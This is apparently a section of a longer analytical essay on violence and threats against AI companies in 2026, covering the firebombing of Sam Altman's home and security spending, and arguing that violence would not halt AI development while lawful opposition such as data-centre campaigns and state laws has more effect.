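Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, setting fire to an outside gate. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges* (2026), alleges that he had come to the city to kill Altman, and that at the headquarters he threatened to burn down the building and kill anyone inside.

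Federal prosecutors charged him with attempting to destroy property with explosives and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs. State prosecutors added attempted murder and attempted arson. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, and his lawyer called the charges against him excessive, according to Rodriguez of the Associated Press. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the defence blames acute psychosis. He has a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of a trial, but his lawyers were not requesting that in July. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, and neither case appears to have reached trial by early December.

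Prosecutors say the attacker was carrying a document in which he called for the killing of AI executives and investors, listed names and addresses, and asked others to join him. It ended with a letter telling Altman that if he survived, he should take it as a sign to "redeem" himself. If the allegations are true, the attacker hoped to frighten people across the industry and recruit followers. The attack had no chance of working as coercion, because the letter, as prosecutors describe it, made no specific demand, and nobody could have promised OpenAI that other attackers would stop if it gave way.

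Altman responded with a blog post that included a photograph of his family. According to SFist (2026), he suggested that a critical profile in *The New Yorker* might have played a part, but also wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified". Nothing suggests that OpenAI changed its plans.

### Gunfire, threats and broken windows

Two days after the attack, police arrested two people over possible gunfire near Altman's home. The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman's home, days after Molotov attack* (2026) called it the second security incident at the property. But the police statement, *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026), says officers booked the pair for negligent discharge, which means firing a gun recklessly, not necessarily at anyone. OpenAI told Fox News (2026) that the incident had nothing to do with Altman. On this evidence, it wasn't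 targeted violence.

Some of the threats are equally hard to interpret. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, describes a man who entered the lobby of Anthropic, another leading AI company, on 15 April. He told a guard that one of its executives was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. He may have been making a threat, or he may have believed he was reporting one, and nobody arrested him. A threat to mutilate the children of Anthropic employees, allegedly posted the same month, was much less ambiguous. San Francisco police have responded to several threats against staff at the two companies.

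In 2025, Anthropic called the police about a user who told its chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a rifle and had the company's chief executive "in his sights". Common Dreams, citing the San Francisco Standard, reports that the company told police the user was going to kill everyone at Anthropic. The company did not give police the conversations, so officers could not judge for themselves how serious he was.

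In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after an alleged threat from a man who had belonged to Stop AI, a protest group. WIRED reports that he had announced hours earlier that he was no longer a member. A senior member of OpenAI's security team told employees there was no sign of "active threat activity".

The most destructive recent incident outside the United States was in Montreal in September 2026, when about ten people attacked the offices of Mila, Quebec's AI research institute, and a nearby AI company. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) says the vandals "ransacked" both offices, but the police statement it quotes mentions only smashed windows and graffiti. Police questioned a woman they found nearby and released her without conditions. There is no report that Mila lost any research, and the attackers seem to have targeted buildings, not people.

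Threats have probably become more common, although most of the evidence comes from people who work in security. The Next Web's *Why rising threats against tech executives may signal a deeper crisis* (2026) cites a survey reported by Reuters in which 66% of security chiefs at American technology companies had seen a significant rise in threats of violence against executives over two years, compared with 42% across several industries. Security chiefs know more about these threats than anyone else, but a rise also helps them argue for larger budgets.

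### What the attacks have changed

AI companies have not visibly slowed down. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved problem in one of the hardest sets of mathematics tests, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Anthropic released its most capable public model in November. A halt or a long delay would be obvious by now, but a delay of a week or two could have gone unnoticed because the companies do not publish detailed schedules.

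The official response to the April attack also favoured the industry. The US attorney in San Francisco said he would treat it as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials, and an FBI official promised to protect "our nation's innovation leaders". Governments responded similarly to attacks on animal researchers.

Security is the easiest cost to measure. The top 10% of spenders on executive security pay an average of $1.2 million a year, according to research by the Conference Board, a non-profit research group, and the analytics platform ESGauge (cited in Mother Jones, 2026). The day after the attack, OpenAI was advertising four corporate security jobs, though it may have planned them beforehand.

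The attack on Altman's home can explain only part of the spending on executive security, which was already growing before April. The previous October, Fortune (2025) reported a finding by Allied Universal, a security company, that 40% of technology companies provided protection for executives. Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *The backlash against Big Tech is getting violent* places the attack in a pattern that includes the murder of Brian Thompson, the health insurance executive, in December 2024.

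AI companies can easily afford this protection. Axios' *How the AI backlash could cost investors* (2026) reports that 600 OpenAI employees recently sold shares worth $6.6 billion, an average of $11 million each. One employee's average proceeds would pay for about nine years of protection at $1.2 million a year. Security was a far heavier burden on the Swiss trials of engineered wheat.

The loss of openness may matter more than the money. Ellis and her colleagues found that technology executives were reconsidering how they talk about their products in public. WIRED reported that during the November 2025 alert, OpenAI advised staff to take off their badges when they left the building and not to wear clothes with its logo. Precautions like these are reasonable, but violence by people who distrust AI companies could make the companies harder to scrutinise, because journalists and critics have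 fewer chances to question executives if they appear in public less often.

Violence could also bring critics under closer surveillance. The American Prospect reports that Anthropic is expanding its monitoring of dissent, with in-house intelligence teams and AI that tracks protests in real time. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*, adds that the company lists activism as a "global threat". Anthropic has received genuine threats, so it has good reason to watch for crowds heading to its offices. Classing activism as a threat goes further and might discourage lawful protest. Soon after the April attack, Mother Jones warned that it could be used to justify a surveillance dragnet.

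### How AI differs from the programmes that stopped

Three of the programmes described earlier stopped during or after attacks on the people involved. All three had sponsors in difficulty, which AI's sponsors mostly are not:

| Programme | Who else was doing similar work | The sponsor's position |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt's rockets | Richer countries, one of which later supplied Egypt with missiles | Short of money, industry and skilled people |
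| Gerald Bull's supergun | Almost nobody | Months away from an embargo and a war |
| Lemóniz | Other Spanish plants with the same type of reactor | Losing money and waiting for a political settlement |
| AI development | Rival companies in several countries | Raising its spending |

The number of rivals is probably the most important difference. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have models near the front of the field, and the best Chinese developers are some months behind. If the leading company were four months ahead of the next one and closed tomorrow, the technology would reach any given level about four months later, assuming the rival kept to its own pace. The delay would be shorter if the rival hired the leader's staff and took over its customers, and longer if the rival had relied on copying the leader. Killing one employee would have a far smaller effect than closing the company.

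Much of the knowledge is also public. Researchers publish thousands of papers a year, and several developers release *open models*, which anyone can download, run and modify. Attacking a developer can't remove the copies other people already have. Those people may not know how to train the next model, but they can study and build on the one they have.

AI systems now do some of the research and write most of the code at the leading companies. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science. As companies automate more of this work, each depends less on any one programmer or mathematician. They still need people to choose the problems and decide whether the results make sense, but the number of these essential people could shrink.

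The sponsors are also unusually determined. The Next Web, citing a Bloomberg count, reported that by late October 2026 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, mostly on data centres and what they need. Governments back AI as well, so *V* in the bargaining formula for coercion is extremely large. Investors could still lose confidence if the technology stopped making money, which would threaten these plans much more than anything a lone attacker could do.

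### What happens when senior staff leave

Companies often lose senior researchers without any violence, and these departures give some idea of how well they cope with such losses. "Attention Is All You Need", a 2017 paper by eight Google researchers, introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's chatbots. All eight had left Google by 2023, though one later returned. Google was slow to turn the idea into a popular product, but it still makes some of the world's strongest models, and several of the eight founded companies that also develop AI.

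OpenAI lost senior leaders more suddenly in September 2024, when its chief technology officer, its chief research officer and a vice president of research all announced their departures on the same day. Less than three months later, it announced a model that was much better at mathematics and programming than its predecessors. Most of the work on that model was probably well under way before they left, so the speed of the announcement is weak evidence that the company could make progress without them. Its continued progress over the next two years is stronger evidence.

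These departures test a company less severely than a murder would. People who resign can hand over their work and answer questions afterwards, and the field keeps their skills when they join another company. Their colleagues aren't grieving or afraid. The studies of scientists' deaths suggest that close collaborators would suffer a lasting loss after a murder. Still, the departures show that a large AI company can lose several of its leaders and keep going.

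### Secrecy and scarce skill

The leading companies have become secretive, which is the best argument that losing people would matter more than this. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, its technical report did not disclose the model's size or how the company had trained it. If only a handful of people at one company know a method that nobody has written down, losing them could set back work on that method.

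A researcher's pay reflects what they are worth to one company in a race against others. Meta has offered a few top researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Axios, and such offers suggest that AI companies consider some skills very scarce and hard to replace. But if being three months ahead of a rival is worth billions, a researcher who could provide that lead is worth a very large sum to the company, even if the technology would arrive only three months later without them.

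Secrets in this field also tend not to last. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, which worked through a problem at length before answering, and kept the details of the method secret. Four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model with broadly similar abilities and described how it had trained it. Knowing from OpenAI's release that the approach worked must have helped DeepSeek, but companies chasing a leader usually have that advantage.

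Secrecy might therefore make a death more damaging to one company, and perhaps delay the field by some months if nobody else was close to the same idea. But the death would not stop AI development, because rivals would continue.

### Why groups that want to stop AI reject violence

Some of the groups most worried about AI have explicitly ruled out violence. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI development, requires its protesters to be non-violent. Stop AI uses civil disobedience, such as blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices, and accepts that the police may arrest its members. When it feared in November 2025 that a former member might be dangerous, it said publicly that it had expelled him after he renounced non-violence, and that it had alerted the police and the companies.

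Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, argued in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban. Critics took this as encouragement to extremists. Yudkowsky replied that he meant force by states to uphold an agreement, much as they might enforce other treaties, and that violence by individuals would not work. People can reasonably dislike his proposal, but state enforcement of a publicly agreed rule is very different from one person deciding whom to kill.

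Campaigners have practical as well as moral reasons to reject violence. Most think that only governments can stop a race between companies, so they need legislators to meet them, and few legislators will meet a movement they associate with firebombs. They also need allies inside the companies, and employees who have just received death threats are less likely to confide in protesters.

Violence might in theory help moderates through the radical flank effect, but only if people can tell the moderates from the attackers. A security department that classes activism in general as a threat may not make that distinction, and a busy journalist may not either. Peaceful groups therefore have a strong reason to condemn attacks quickly and to report people who worry them, as Stop AI did.

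### Do warnings of catastrophe encourage violence?

Moreno-Gama had written about AI's danger to humanity and "our impending extinction", according to court documents reported by Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026). Some people conclude that those who warn of extinction share the blame. The argument has some force, because someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone could see attacking them as self-defence, and an unstable person may be especially likely to reason this way.

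But the industry has issued the same warnings. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so if predicting catastrophe is incitement, they are guilty of it too. The other side, which includes the experts Combs cites, blames the companies' claims that AI is inevitable. The two explanations are compatible, since a person who hears that AI is both deadly and unstoppable may feel worse than one who hears only one of those claims.

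Neither message can be a strong cause by itself, because so many people have heard both. Krištopaitytė reports that 52% of Americans now worry about AI, which would be well over 100 million adults, but only a handful have threatened or attacked anyone over it. If Moreno-Gama's lawyer is right about the psychosis, it may explain more about the April attack than anything Moreno-Gama had read, though the ideas a disturbed person has absorbed can still influence whom he targets.

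The step from "AI may kill us all" to "I should kill an AI executive" also depends on the premise that the killing would prevent the catastrophe. Evidence from other technologies gives almost no support to that premise, and the number of AI developers makes it even less plausible. People who warn about extinction can point this out without softening their warning. They may be wrong about the risk, but they shouldn't have to keep quiet because someone might draw a bad conclusion, any more than climate scientists should.

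Critics can argue that a company's plans are reckless without calling its staff murderers, and the accusation does not make the argument more convincing. Altman's call to calm the rhetoric was fair when applied to language of that kind. It would be less fair to use it against a critical magazine profile, since reporters are supposed to write critically about powerful people.

### Permits, ballots and state laws

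Lawful opposition has had much larger effects than violence. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 American data-centre projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March 2026. That was the most Data Center Watch had recorded in any quarter. The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the same three months, according to Fortune (2026), which also mentions proposals in about a dozen state legislatures.

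The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* (2026) includes projects in its total that were only delayed. Developers also sometimes apply for several sites when they mean to build on one, so losing a site may not mean losing a data centre. And it can be hard to tell whether a project stalled because of local opposition or because it could not get enough electricity. Even so, the investment bank Jefferies told clients that the opposition and the cancellations were "sapping confidence", Axios reported in May.

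By CNBC's count, reported by Political Wire, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres in November 2026 and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to the news site Capital B.

Most of these opponents object to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution, and are not trying to stop AI. Many would presumably be satisfied if the company paid for its own power or built somewhere else. Blocking a data centre may therefore only move its computing to another county or country, usually without users noticing. Refusals slow AI development as a whole only if companies can't find another suitable site in time, or if so many places refuse that building becomes much more expensive. According to The Next Web, opposition is starting to affect whether the industry can build as well as where. That may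 be true of some projects, but the $3 trillion in commitments suggests that companies still expect to build most of what they want.

Companies cannot avoid state laws on AI itself as easily by moving a building. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. None of these laws stops research, and most of their supporters did not intend them to. But they apply to competing large developers alike, so a company that complies does not lose its customers to one that ignores the rules.

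An AI company that stopped out of fear of violence would lose its business to rivals, as the small Yorkshire workshops that gave up their machines did. A law, unlike violence, can bind every company in a country at once, but developers abroad could still continue. So campaigners who want AI development to stop everywhere ask for an international agreement, which is much harder to get than a vote against one data centre.
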